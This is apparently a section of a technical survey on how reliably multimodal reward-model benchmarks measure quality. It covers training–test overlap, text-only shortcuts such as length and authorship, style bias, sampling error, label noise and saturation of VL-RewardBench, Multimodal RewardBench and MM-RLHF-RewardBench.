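*BaseReward* reports very high hallucination scores after training on RLAIF-V alone (92.4%) or MMPR alone (95.5%). Zhang and colleagues say the datasets "notably enhance results on the hallucination dimension". The audit suggests another possible reason, at least for RLAIF-V.

A rough calculation shows that overlap with RLAIF-V can't account for all of the model's 92.4% accuracy on hallucination pairs. The model got 692 of the 749 pairs right. Suppose that all 326 overlapping pairs are hallucination pairs, which is plausible because RLAIF-V supplied part of that category. Even if the model got all of those right, it must also have got 366 of the other 423 right, or 87%.

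But those other pairs may be fairly easy for a reward model. On the same assumption, the edited-caption model from the audit got about 92% of them right, with a frozen backbone and no overlap. If the RLAIF-V model had scored 60% on the overlapping pairs instead of 100%, its hallucination accuracy would have been 75%. Overlap could therefore have added between 0 and about 17 points, and only a score on the clean pairs would narrow that range.

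Even this estimate is impossible for MMPR because the audit didn't cover it. Its 95.5% may come from overlap, from training pairs that resemble the test, or from a real improvement in spotting errors.

Other results in *BaseReward* suggest that exposure doesn't always produce a very high score. The scalar model trained only on the R1-Reward data got 78.4% of the hallucination pairs right, almost the same as the edited-caption model's 78.1%, even though its training data would include about 41,000 RLAIF-V pairs if the sampling was proportional. The finished BaseReward model also scored 81.8% on the reasoning pairs, 17 points above R1-Reward. RLAIF-V is unlikely to explain that lead, because a model trained on it alone got only 55.4% of the reasoning pairs right.

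BaseReward's high score on VL-RewardBench may therefore be partly inflated, but we can't tell from the published evidence by how much. Comparing BaseReward with R1-Reward doesn't remove the problem, because it trained on more of RLAIF-V than R1-Reward did.

### Identical pairs, shared images and similar data

Some kinds of overlap between training and test data distort a score more than others. The worst is an identical pair, with the same image, prompt, answers and label in both sets. A reward model can get that pair right because it has memorized which answer won, so its score on the pair is no evidence that it can pick the better answer in a new one.

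A shared image with new answers is less serious, but it can still help the model on the test. For example, a training pair might reward a caption for mentioning a red fence, and a test pair might show the same photograph with a different caption about a blue fence. The model may have learned what is in that photograph without getting better at judging fences in other images. A shared prompt is often not a problem, since thousands of pairs may use "Describe this image". Zhang and colleagues kept duplicate questions in MM-RLHF because the same question can have a completely different answer for another image.

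The mildest case is test data from the same distribution as the training data, where the images and prompts are new but come from the same sources, and the same models wrote the answers or the same annotators labeled them. This is the normal way to test a model in most of machine learning. A company that trains a reward model on its own annotators' choices, for use on its own customers' questions, should test it on held-out questions of the same kind. Such a test is also fair when every model in the comparison trained on the same data, as in Zou and colleagues' experiments.

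Training on data similar to a benchmark's makes the score misleading when only some of the compared models had that data, or when developers present the score as evidence of generalisation. *R1-Reward* (Zhang et al.) makes this criticism of MM-RLHF-Reward-7B, whose training data closely matches MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The criticism is right, but it also applies to most of the R1-Reward model's own score on that benchmark, because the model trained on every MM-RLHF subset the paper lists (long answers, short answers, multiple choice and safety).

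A model can score high on the 170 test pairs without training on familiar data. In *BaseReward*, the model trained on the best text-only dataset got only eight fewer pairs right than the one trained on the R1-Reward data. The R1-Reward list also has no video subset, yet the finished BaseReward model got 22 of the 25 video pairs right. However, if the test pairs are still in the MM-RLHF training files, all of these models except the text-only one may have seen identical pairs. Comparing the files would show whether the test pairs are there.

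Training data can resemble a benchmark without sharing any source with it. The edited captions of Li and colleagues, for example, are much like POVID's rejected answers, which may be why their model did so well on the hallucination pairs outside the overlap. This resemblance isn't contamination, and image hashing wouldn't detect it, but it makes a high score on those pairs weaker evidence of how well the model would judge errors that a policy makes on its own.

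### The Skywork-Reward case

Text reward models had the same problem in 2024. The two Skywork-Reward models, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, were near the top of RewardBench, then the standard text benchmark, when researchers found that part of the models' training data overlapped with the benchmark's prompts. The Skywork team searched for runs of words shared with the test prompts and removed about 5,000 of roughly 80,000 training pairs. They published the cleaned dataset and retrained both models, which scored about as well on RewardBench as the originals.

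The overlap was real, but it apparently did not cause the high scores. In the RLAIF-V audit, by contrast, the fine-tuned model's lead disappeared without the overlapping pairs. An overlap count alone would not have distinguished these two cases. Distinguishing them required retrained models in one case and scores on a clean subset in the other.

### How to check and what to publish

A useful overlap report would give separate counts for matching images, matching image-prompt pairs, and full matches that include the answers, because a single total mixes near-certain memorisation with harmless coincidence. Text matching alone worked for Skywork-Reward, but it suits multimodal data poorly because it flags generic questions asked about unrelated images and misses copied images with reworded questions.

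Scoring models on the clean subset requires no new training, but the remaining pairs may be easier or harder than the ones removed. The edited-caption model's score rose from 70.9% to 74.7% only because the benchmark had changed. A team that reports its own model's score on the 921 clean pairs must therefore score its baselines on the same pairs instead of copying their published results.

Removing the overlap from the training data and retraining, as the Skywork team did, keeps the full benchmark and the old baselines usable. It takes more compute, especially for a model trained on 2.8 million pairs, and only the developers or someone else with access to all of the data can do it.

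New prompts avoid the problem for a while. Li and colleagues chose MMMU-Pro and MathVerse for VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs partly to reduce the risk of contamination. RewardBench 2, a later text benchmark, uses new prompts written by people. But once a benchmark is public, its pairs can end up in later training sets. Keeping the pairs private prevents this, but then outsiders can't check the labels.

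None of these checks covers the backbone's pretraining. A vision-language model's pretraining data may have included a benchmark's images or answer keys, and developers rarely publish enough about that data to rule this out. Testing the same backbone as a judge without reward training helps, since it has the same pretraining. If the backbone already does unusually well on some part of a benchmark, the reward model's high score there shouldn't be attributed to reward training.

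## Can a reward model score well without judging the image?

A reward model can pick the chosen answer without using the image, even on pairs it has never seen. The two answers may differ in length, tone or author. If one of these features correlates strongly enough with the label, the model can learn that feature instead of learning to check answers against images. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

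### Taking the picture away

An obvious test is to remove the images and see how far accuracy falls. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this with three preference datasets in *The Devil Is in the Details*. They trained a scalar reward model built on InternVL2-8B on each dataset and tested it on held-out prompts from the same dataset, with no images shared between training and test. They then removed the images from training, testing, or both.

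| Images in training | Images in test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

The models that never saw the images were on average only 1.2 points less accurate than those that did. POVID is the extreme case, because the errors inserted into it often read like unrequested details, which a model can spot without knowing what the photo shows.

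Length explains only part of the text-only models' accuracy. The chosen answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. But when the team balanced the test sets for length, the models lost little accuracy, so they must have been using other cues too.

The models did not transfer well to other datasets. When trained and tested with images, they averaged 91.4% on their own dataset and 68.1% on the other two. The POVID model scored 100% on its own dataset but 47.8% on RLHF-V. The amount of data doesn't seem to be the reason, since cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 prompts to 3,000 lowered scores on the other datasets by only half a point.

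Some of that fall may have nothing to do with shortcuts, because the labels mean different things: VLFeedback records GPT-4V's preferences, while RLHF-V records people's corrections. To isolate the effect of shortcuts, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set according to whether the text-only model got the pair right. The ordinary model was 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs the text-only model got right than on those it got wrong. This figure probably overstates the effect of shortcuts, because both models tend to get hard or mislabelled pairs wrong whether or not they share a shortcut.

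Their proposed remedy gives better evidence. It trains a text-only model alongside the main one and weights each pair by

weight = L(text) / (L(text) + L(main)),

where L is each model's Bradley-Terry loss on the pair. If the main model's loss is 0.3, a pair that the text-only model finds easy (loss 0.1) gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it gets wrong (loss 1.2) gets 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the picture helps. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and accuracy on the familiar ones fell by 1.2 points. Since only the weights changed, shortcuts had probably caused a good part of the original drop.

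All three datasets also supplied pairs to VL-RewardBench, so shortcuts that a reward model learns from one of them may also work on the benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty filter may have removed some pairs with obvious cues. Testing a text-only model trained on the same data would show how many remain.

### Training on text, testing with images

*BaseReward* trained some reward models without images, and they did well on Multimodal RewardBench. The models still received the images during the test, so their scores don't show whether the benchmark can be solved without looking at them. The labels may be predictable from the text alone, or the backbone's existing ability to read images may have been enough.

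The results on the visual question answering pairs support the second explanation. Many of the answers are a single letter or number, which leaves little text to exploit. The models trained on the four text datasets in the final recipe still got 83% to 86% of these pairs right, about the same as the model trained on the R1-Reward data (84%). Most of that ability probably came from the backbone. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B that picks the more probable answer gets 89%.

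The same text-trained models did much worse than the best image-trained ones on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. Models may need training on images to spot small invented details, or the image datasets may contain the same textual clues to the right answer as the test. Rerunning all of these models without the test images would help separate the two explanations, but the *BaseReward* experiments don't include this.

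### The bias pairs

In the bias pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, the chosen answer is always "unclear", so a fixed rule of picking that answer solves them all. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues trained linear heads on four backbones using the same recipe, and the heads scored from 18.7% to 99.8% on these pairs. The last column below is calculated from the other two and the number of pairs.

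| Backbone | Bias pairs | All released pairs | Without the bias pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 99.8% | 70.8% | 67.3% |
| 4B | 95.1% | 72.4% | 69.7% |
| 8B | 18.7% | 65.9% | 71.6% |
| 32B | 74.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |

The 8B model scores lowest of the four on the full set, but accuracy rises steadily with model size when the bias pairs are excluded. Bias pairs make up 10.8% of the released pairs, so the 81-point gap between the 2B and 8B models on those pairs shifts the overall comparison by almost 9 points.

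Li and colleagues attribute the gap to length. They trained eight more heads at each of these two sizes, in a shorter setup, and measured the correlation between a head's scores and the length of the answers. The 2B heads tended to score shorter answers higher (a correlation of −0.57) and averaged 96.7% on the bias pairs, while the 8B heads tended to score longer answers higher (+0.44) and averaged 56.9%.

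I'm not convinced that length is the whole explanation. In the example pair that Yasunaga and colleagues print, the chosen answer is "Unclear." and the rejected one is "Poor.", which is shorter. A preference for shorter answers would get this pair wrong, so it could explain the results only if many of the other rejected answers are longer. The heads may instead have learned to score the word "unclear" high or low, which, like a preference for short answers, would not depend on the photograph.

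A high score on this category doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. *DT2IT-MRM* reports 99.8% for GPT-5.2, and that score may well reflect a correct judgement that a photograph can't settle whether someone is rich. But no pair in the category penalises a judge for always choosing "unclear". Adding questions that the photograph does answer, with "unclear" as the rejected answer, would fix this. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a text-only benchmark, does something similar for refusals. The refusal is the chosen answer for 284 of its safety prompts, which make harmful requests, and the rejected answer for another 157, which only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

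R1-Reward scores 99.6% on the bias pairs, and how much they contribute to its lead depends on which model it is compared with. Excluding them reduces its lead on Multimodal RewardBench only from 9.4 points to 8.3 against the finished BaseReward model, but from 17.7 points to 11.1 against the scalar model trained on the same data. Averaged over that benchmark and VL-RewardBench, the lead over the scalar model falls from 6.8 points to 3.5, so about half of the apparent advantage in that experiment comes from a preference for one word. In the disputed rerun of R1-Reward in *DT2IT-MRM*, the bias pairs were its best category, at 80.9%, and excluding them lowers its overall score from 53.0% to 49.6%.

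### Style and authorship

RM-Bench has the clearest design for measuring how much style sways a reward model. For most of its 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer. (An uncensored model wrote the harmful ones.) GPT-4o also produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing each of the three chosen versions with each of the three rejected versions gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three settings:

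| Setting | Style of the chosen answer | A model that judges only style | A model that judges only content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | More elaborate than the rejected one | 100% | Its usual accuracy |
| Normal | The same | 50% | Its usual accuracy |
| Hard | Plainer than the rejected one | 0% | Its usual accuracy |

The gap between the easy and hard scores shows how much style affects the model's judgments. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best text reward models in 2024, averaged 70.1% over the three settings, but according to the abstract, leading models scored only 46.6% when style worked against the correct answer.

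In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

Even the normal setting doesn't fully control for length. Among the detailed plain-text chat answers, rejected answers average 406 tokens and chosen ones 351, so a model that favours long answers is at a disadvantage there too.

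Researchers still use RM-Bench. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports its three settings separately. *BaseReward* uses it as a text benchmark, but its tables give only the overall score, so readers can't tell whether style or content caused the errors. Nothing in the design is specific to text, so a multimodal version could rewrite answers about an image in the same three styles.

Authorship can mislead a reward model as badly as formatting can. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions over a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. When choosing among a model's captions, it picked ones with more invented objects than a random choice would. A second head, trained to prefer the model's captions over edited copies, scored 68.9%. The first head had apparently learned to recognise human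 writing. Models wrote most of the longer answers in the benchmark, and among those, the more human-looking answer seems more likely to be the worse one.

A reward model can accidentally learn a similar shortcut from ordinary preference data by picking up on whose style usually wins. According to *DT2IT-MRM*, the chosen answers in MM-RLHF often come from the stronger models, and a single model wrote the rejected answers in some parts of the data behind IXC-2.5-Reward. The *DT2IT-MRM* pipeline is meant to prevent this by having one model write all the answers to a given prompt. If all of those answers are good, the same model answers again from a noisy copy of the image, which tends to produce mistakes in the same style. If all are bad, a stronger model writes a better answer using the reference solution, which partly brings back the difference in authorship.

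The team's data beat four existing datasets at equal size, but it's unclear how much the single-author rule contributed, because every pipeline version in their ablations uses it. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.2's scoring and the reference answers.

### Why matching lengths is not enough

Benchmark builders guard against these shortcuts in some categories by matching answer lengths or taking both answers from one model. Yasunaga and colleagues also tell judges in the prompt not to let length influence them, though a scalar reward model normally doesn't get this instruction.

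In a test, equal lengths work as intended, because a preference for long answers can't earn any points. In training data they do less than one might expect. Suppose that a model's score is a × quality + b × length. If the two answers in a pair differ by q in quality and not at all in length, the loss is

−log σ(aq).

The length weight b has dropped out, so training on such pairs provides no signal for changing it. The model can therefore keep whatever length preference its backbone started with.

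Now suppose that the better answer is longer by an amount d in half of the pairs and shorter by d in the other half. The average loss is

½ × [ −log σ(aq + bd) − log σ(aq − bd) ],

which is lowest at b = 0. With aq = 1, the loss is 0.31 when bd = 0 and 0.41 when bd = 1. To teach a model to ignore length, the data needs pairs in which length varies but doesn't predict the label.

About two thirds of Li and colleagues' edited captions have exactly the same length as the original, yet the trained heads had strong length preferences, in opposite directions at 2B and 8B. Most comparisons in their loss also pair captions of different images, whose lengths are not matched.

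### When a text cue is good evidence

Some cues in the text are valid evidence of which answer is better. An answer that contradicts itself or makes an arithmetic error is worse whatever the image shows. Yasunaga and colleagues told their annotators to count major omissions as errors, and gave the caption "this is a photo of a person" as an example of an inadequate answer. On captioning prompts like this, the longer caption will often be better. Some of the 85% that a text-only model scored on VLFeedback surely comes from valid cues like these.

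One way to tell whether a cue reflects real quality or a quirk of the dataset is to test it on another dataset. A cue that reflects quality should still work when different people or models supply the answers. The text-only models in *The Devil Is in the Details* did well on their own datasets and poorly on others, so much of what they had learned was probably specific to how each dataset was made. RM-Bench largely avoids this question in its factual, mathematics and coding pairs, because the rejected answer contains a mistake that better formatting can't make up for.

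### Controls worth reporting

Three inexpensive controls would tell readers much more than a single accuracy figure.

| Control | What a score close to the reward model's own would mean |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | Length alone could explain the result |
| Remove the image | The text is enough to get most pairs right |
| Swap in an unrelated image | What the picture shows has little effect on accuracy |

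Papers should report the accuracy of the length rule, which picks the longer answer and needs no model, for each category. The rule would score 67.8% on RLHF-V and 31.5% on POVID, and the average of about 50% would hide two strong length biases. A score far below 50% is also a warning, because picking the shorter answer would then work well.

Removing the image is most informative when a team also trains a second model without images, because a model trained with images may do badly without them just because the input is unfamiliar. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, models trained and tested without images averaged 90.1%, while models that lost their images only at test time averaged 88.5%. A high text-only score means that the benchmark can't distinguish a model that uses the image from one that doesn't, though the full model may still be using the image to reach the same verdicts.

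Replacing each image with an unrelated one keeps the input normal, so a fall in accuracy is easier to interpret. Researchers should also count how many individual verdicts change, because gains and losses can cancel out in the overall accuracy. If accuracy drops below 50%, the model may well be using the image, because chosen answers often contain more specific details and an unrelated image will contradict more of them.

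Data made by editing answers needs another check, because a model may learn to detect edits rather than errors. Li and colleagues tested this in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Their 2B head ranked a caption above a copy with one false edit at least 93% of the time, but above a copy with a harmless edit only 51% of the time, so it was not just detecting edits. An untrained judge that picks the more probable text preferred the original to the harmless edit 91% of the time. The 8B head preferred the original only 29% of the time, which is harder to explain.

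The most demanding control replaces the image with one that reverses the correct label. For example, the model compares the captions about a red fence and a blue fence twice, once with a photograph of each fence. A model that ignores the photograph picks the same caption both times, so it gets exactly one of the two comparisons right and scores 50%, however good its text cues are.

Such image pairs take little compute to make. For their experiments on image generation, Li and colleagues generated one picture from a description and another from an edited copy of it, using the same random starting point for both. The two pictures are similar and should differ mainly in the edited fact. Rendering 1,212 prompts this way took five GPU-hours. Someone would still have to check that each picture matches its description, since image generators make mistakes with colours, counts and positions.

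## Can the benchmarks still tell good reward models apart?

Even a benchmark with no leaked pairs or shortcuts can fail to separate two reward models if it has too few pairs, some of its labels are wrong, or the best models already get almost everything right. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues report 91.76% for BaseReward and 92.94% for its two-model ensemble. The benchmark has 170 pairs, so the ensemble got two more right than BaseReward, 158 compared with 156.

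### Sampling error

If someone built another test of 170 pairs in the same way, BaseReward would probably get a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of such chance differences. For a model that gets a share p of n independent pairs right, it is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.918 and n = 170, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, either way, so a lead of 1.2 points is well within it.

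The gap between two models is less certain than either score, because both scores vary. If they vary independently, the standard error of the gap is

√( SE₁² + SE₂² ),

which is 2.9 points for BaseReward and its ensemble. The table below gives the figures for models that are about 80% accurate.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Standard error | 95% margin for one score | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
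| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | 3.1 points | 6.0 points | 8.5 points |
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Multimodal RewardBench (released pairs) | 4,711 | 0.6 points | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

By this standard, *DT2IT-MRM* clearly beats BaseReward on Multimodal RewardBench, where it leads by 6.5 points, or more than seven standard errors. On VL-RewardBench, it leads by 83.5% to 82.2%, a difference of less than one standard error.

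Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues' largest probe leads GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, or 3.6 standard errors, but by only half a point on Multimodal RewardBench. They calculate that confirming the smaller lead at two standard errors would take 13 times the number of pairs released, or about 60,000.

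Macro accuracy is noisier than accuracy over all pairs, because small categories count as much as large ones. BaseReward's macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 for its overall accuracy. Most of the uncertainty in its macro accuracy comes from the general category, which has 181 pairs.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but those in MM-RLHF-RewardBench aren't, because each prompt supplies several. A model that misreads a prompt's image may get all of that prompt's pairs wrong. With 3.7 pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same prompt, BaseReward's margin of error would grow from about 4 points to 5.6.

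### How many prompts are behind Acc+?

Acc+ counts prompts instead of pairs, so its margin is much wider. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues say they drew ten prompts from each category. The results have five categories, which suggests 50 prompts, but the published scores point to 46. BaseReward's 80.43% is 37/46, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 65.22% is 30/46, and all the Acc+ scores Chen and colleagues list are also multiples of 1/46, apart from rounding.

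With 46 prompts, each one is worth 2.2 points, and BaseReward's score has a margin of error of 11.5 points either way. Its 15.2-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A few scores in *BaseReward* don't fit 46 prompts, and some of these may come from a smaller test set. In the backbone comparison, all the Qwen results match 170 pairs and 46 prompts. None of the four InternVL results does, but all four match 153 pairs and 37 prompts. If the InternVL models were tested on fewer pairs, then the gap of almost 10 points between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on this benchmark is between scores measured on different sets of pairs.

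### Paired tests

Two models that take the same test tend to find the same pairs hard. A paired test makes use of this by ignoring every pair that both models get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number of pairs that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these b + c pairs is like a coin toss, and

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

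should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. For small counts, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

BaseReward got seven more prompts fully right than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got 30. If BaseReward got those same 30 right and seven others, a split that uneven (7 to 0) would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. If it got ten right that Claude missed, and missed three that Claude got right, the probability would be 9%. The published scores are the same in both cases, but only the first difference would usually count as statistically significant.

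The significance of *DT2IT-MRM*'s 16-pair lead on VL-RewardBench also depends on how often exactly one of the two models was right. If that happened on 60 pairs, z is about 2.1, and if it happened on 200, z is about 1.1. Finding the actual number requires each model's verdict on each pair. The benchmark papers don't release these verdicts, so Li and colleagues had to use unpaired standard errors for their GPT-4o comparisons. Rerunning a model can supply the verdicts if the model is available, but BaseReward's developers haven't released theirs. Publishing a small file with one verdict per pair would solve this problem.

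Even those verdicts wouldn't show whether the ensemble is better than BaseReward alone. In the most favourable case, the ensemble corrected two of BaseReward's errors and made no new ones. If the two were equally accurate, two such differences would both favour the same one half the time by chance.

### Wrong and disputed labels

More pairs reduce sampling error but do nothing about wrong labels. Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong, and that a model's own mistakes are unrelated to them. A model whose true accuracy is a then scores

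a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

If 5% of labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% score 77% and 86%, and a perfect model scores 95%. This much noise barely affects comparisons between mediocre models, but it matters much more for comparisons between the best ones. Five percent of 170 pairs is eight or nine pairs, and the BaseReward ensemble misses only 12, so with that much noise most of its apparent errors could be mistakes in the labels.

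Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how noisy the labels are. Li and colleagues measured it for VL-RewardBench on 100 pairs, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa for different pairs of annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 and averaged 0.70. If both labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.70 means that two annotators agreed on 85% of comparisons. Two annotators would agree about that often if each were right 92% of the time and their errors were independent. A perfect judge would then match one annotator's labels 92% of the time.

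A reward model could score above that 92% on the benchmark, because the benchmark makers' later checks should have removed many errors. A model can also score higher by learning the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

For Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues had three people mark answers as correct or incorrect, and all three agreed 75% of the time. Agreement was 61% in early trials and rose after the team told annotators to look for major errors and omissions and to ignore debatable details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. If the annotators made mistakes independently, 75% agreement would mean that each was right about 91% of the time and the majority about 98% of the time. But people often find the same cases difficult, so the majority's true error rate is probably higher than 2%.

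Judging which of two answers is better proved harder to agree on. The team reports a "non-disagreement" rate of 0.75, even though annotators could also call the answers equal. The general preference pairs that made it into the benchmark still separate judges poorly:

| Judge | All 5,211 pairs | General preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.0% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.0% | 67.7% |
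| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 62.4% | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 52.4% | 65.8% |

The five judges' scores differ by almost 20 points overall but by only about 3 on preference. With 654 preference pairs, a 3-point difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the labels depend so much on individual taste that no judge can get far past 70%, or perhaps all five share a weakness. Labels from a second, larger group of people would help decide between these two explanations.

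Multimodal RewardBench 2 seems to leave more room for improvement. Hu and colleagues report human accuracy above 90%, while the best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 76.3%.

### Which benchmarks are saturated?

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues published scores on the older benchmarks for three proprietary models from 2025. The table lists these scores beside the best results since each benchmark's release.

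| Benchmark | Best at release | Best since | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (macro) | 62.5% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 82.9% (BaseReward ensemble) | 75.0% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Multimodal RewardBench (released pairs) | 73.4% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 82.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 64.6% | 78.2% | 82.4% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 82.0% (MM-RLHF-Reward-7B) | 92.9% (BaseReward ensemble) | 71.8% | 70.0% | 70.6% |

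MM-RLHF-RewardBench is saturated for the best reward models. In an unpaired comparison, a new model would have to cut the ensemble's 12 errors to four for its lead to be statistically significant. The best model Yang and colleagues trained scores 92.4%, getting one more pair wrong than the ensemble.

General-purpose models still score about 20 points lower than specialised reward models, so the benchmark can separate the two groups. The three specialised models in the table are only three pairs apart, which is too close for the benchmark to rank them.

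On VL-RewardBench, the top models' scores are too close to rank them. BaseReward, its ensemble and the two versions of *DT2IT-MRM* score between 82.2% and 84.4% on all pairs, and a reliable difference needs about 3 points. They are all far ahead of models such as Skywork-VL Reward, which scores about 73%. BaseReward already gets 92.2% of the hallucination pairs right, so most of the room for improvement is in the other two categories, which have only 498 pairs between them.

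Parts of Multimodal RewardBench are saturated, but the benchmark as a whole is not. R1-Reward scores 99.6% on the bias pairs, and Li and colleagues' largest probe scores 91.1% on visual question answering. These two categories make up 36% of the released pairs. Coding is still hard for most models.

The proprietary models' scores may be unreliable. On the released pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, GPT-5 scores 64.6%, 8 points below the older GPT-4o's 72.8%. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 12 points below what *BaseReward* reports for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Differences in prompts, answer order or the handling of unreadable verdicts are a more likely cause than both companies making their models so much worse at judging answers. These differences could hide how close a well-prompted model is to the top.

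The newest proprietary judges in these comparisons, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. Models released in 2026 may score considerably higher, so the results for Multimodal RewardBench 2 show only that it wasn't saturated when it came out.

### What happened to RewardBench

Leading text reward models had already scored above 90% on RewardBench by late 2024, the year Lambert and colleagues released it. The benchmark consists of preference pairs for ordinary chat, tricky chat questions, safety and reasoning, along with pairs from older preference datasets. It mostly reused prompts from existing tests.

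*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The team checked the prompts against 20 widely used tests and found no overlap. In five of the six domains, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two answers.

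| Domain | Prompts | How the wrong answers are wrong | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain errors, some made on purpose | 87.2% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach a wrong result | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when the model should not | 96.9% |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4% |
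| Ties | 102 | They are incorrect, beside several correct answers | 90.6% |

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because they must rank the right answer above three wrong answers instead of one. Suppose a model ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 95% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the right answer above all three 0.95³ = 86% of the time. They aren't fully independent, since they share the right answer, so the real drop would be a little smaller. Still, the change in format could account for a large part of the 20 points.

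The new benchmark had weaknesses from the start. Safety and focus supply half of the prompts, and the best models already score 97% or more on them. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so the remaining differences depend heavily on the three small domains. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 84.1%, and the next model has 82.1%. That gap is roughly 1.3 standard errors, which is too small to tell with confidence which model is better, even on this harder benchmark.

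### What each remedy costs

Using more answers per prompt makes it easier to tell models apart. Two models that win 90% and 95% of single comparisons would score 73% and 86% with four answers, again assuming independence, so a gap of 5 points becomes 13. A benchmark would need only about a third as many prompts to separate them. But each prompt takes more work, because someone has to make sure that all three wrong answers are worse than the right one.

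Ranking many answers takes even more work. Yang and colleagues collected about 190 human comparisons per question for their video benchmark. With 495 questions, the standard error of a model's accuracy is still 2.2 points, and their reward model beat GPT-5 by three questions (50.7% to 50.1%). On their 240-prompt image benchmark, the same reward model got only two more prompts right than its untrained backbone.

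Ties test whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers, which ordinary pairs don't test. If the question asks for a colour of the rainbow, the model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above "brown". Malik and colleagues give credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that scores red at 2.0, green at 1.4 and brown at 1.1 gets the first credit but not the second, because the gap is 0.3 and the spread is 0.6. Each question needs several answers that are clearly equally good. The team wrote only 102 questions, by hand with help from AI models. Such questions would probably be harder to find for images, where one of two correct descriptions usually has more detail.

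A new task gives models room to improve because nobody has tuned a reward model for it yet. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) presents a video benchmark whose answers include long written reasoning and average 1,143 tokens, compared with 133 in Omni-RewardBench and 104 in VideoRewardBench, two earlier benchmarks with video. Longer answers are closer to what current video models write, but people need more time to check them. The benchmark takes a majority vote over several verdicts, which reduces the effect of answer order but multiplies the computation generative judges need. Older reward models have no scores on a new benchmark until somebody runs them on it.

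Selecting harder pairs is the easiest way to lower scores, but also the riskiest, because a wrong label makes a pair look hard. In VL-RewardBench, human checkers threw out 2,853 of the 3,785 pairs the filter had selected. If they missed just one bad pair in 30, about 98 of the remaining 932 pairs, more than a tenth, would be bad. BaseReward's score of 92.2% on the hallucination pairs is some evidence that few labels there are wrong, but a model trained on the source datasets may score well partly because it learned their wrong labels.

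People could help tell hard pairs from bad ones by re-examining the pairs that the best models get wrong. The BaseReward ensemble gets 12 pairs wrong on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Even at eight minutes each, the time the original annotators took on a long question, checking these pairs would take less than two hours. The checkers should also see a random sample of pairs that the models got right, without knowing which are which, because correcting only the apparent errors could raise the models' scores but not lower them.

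## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse policy?

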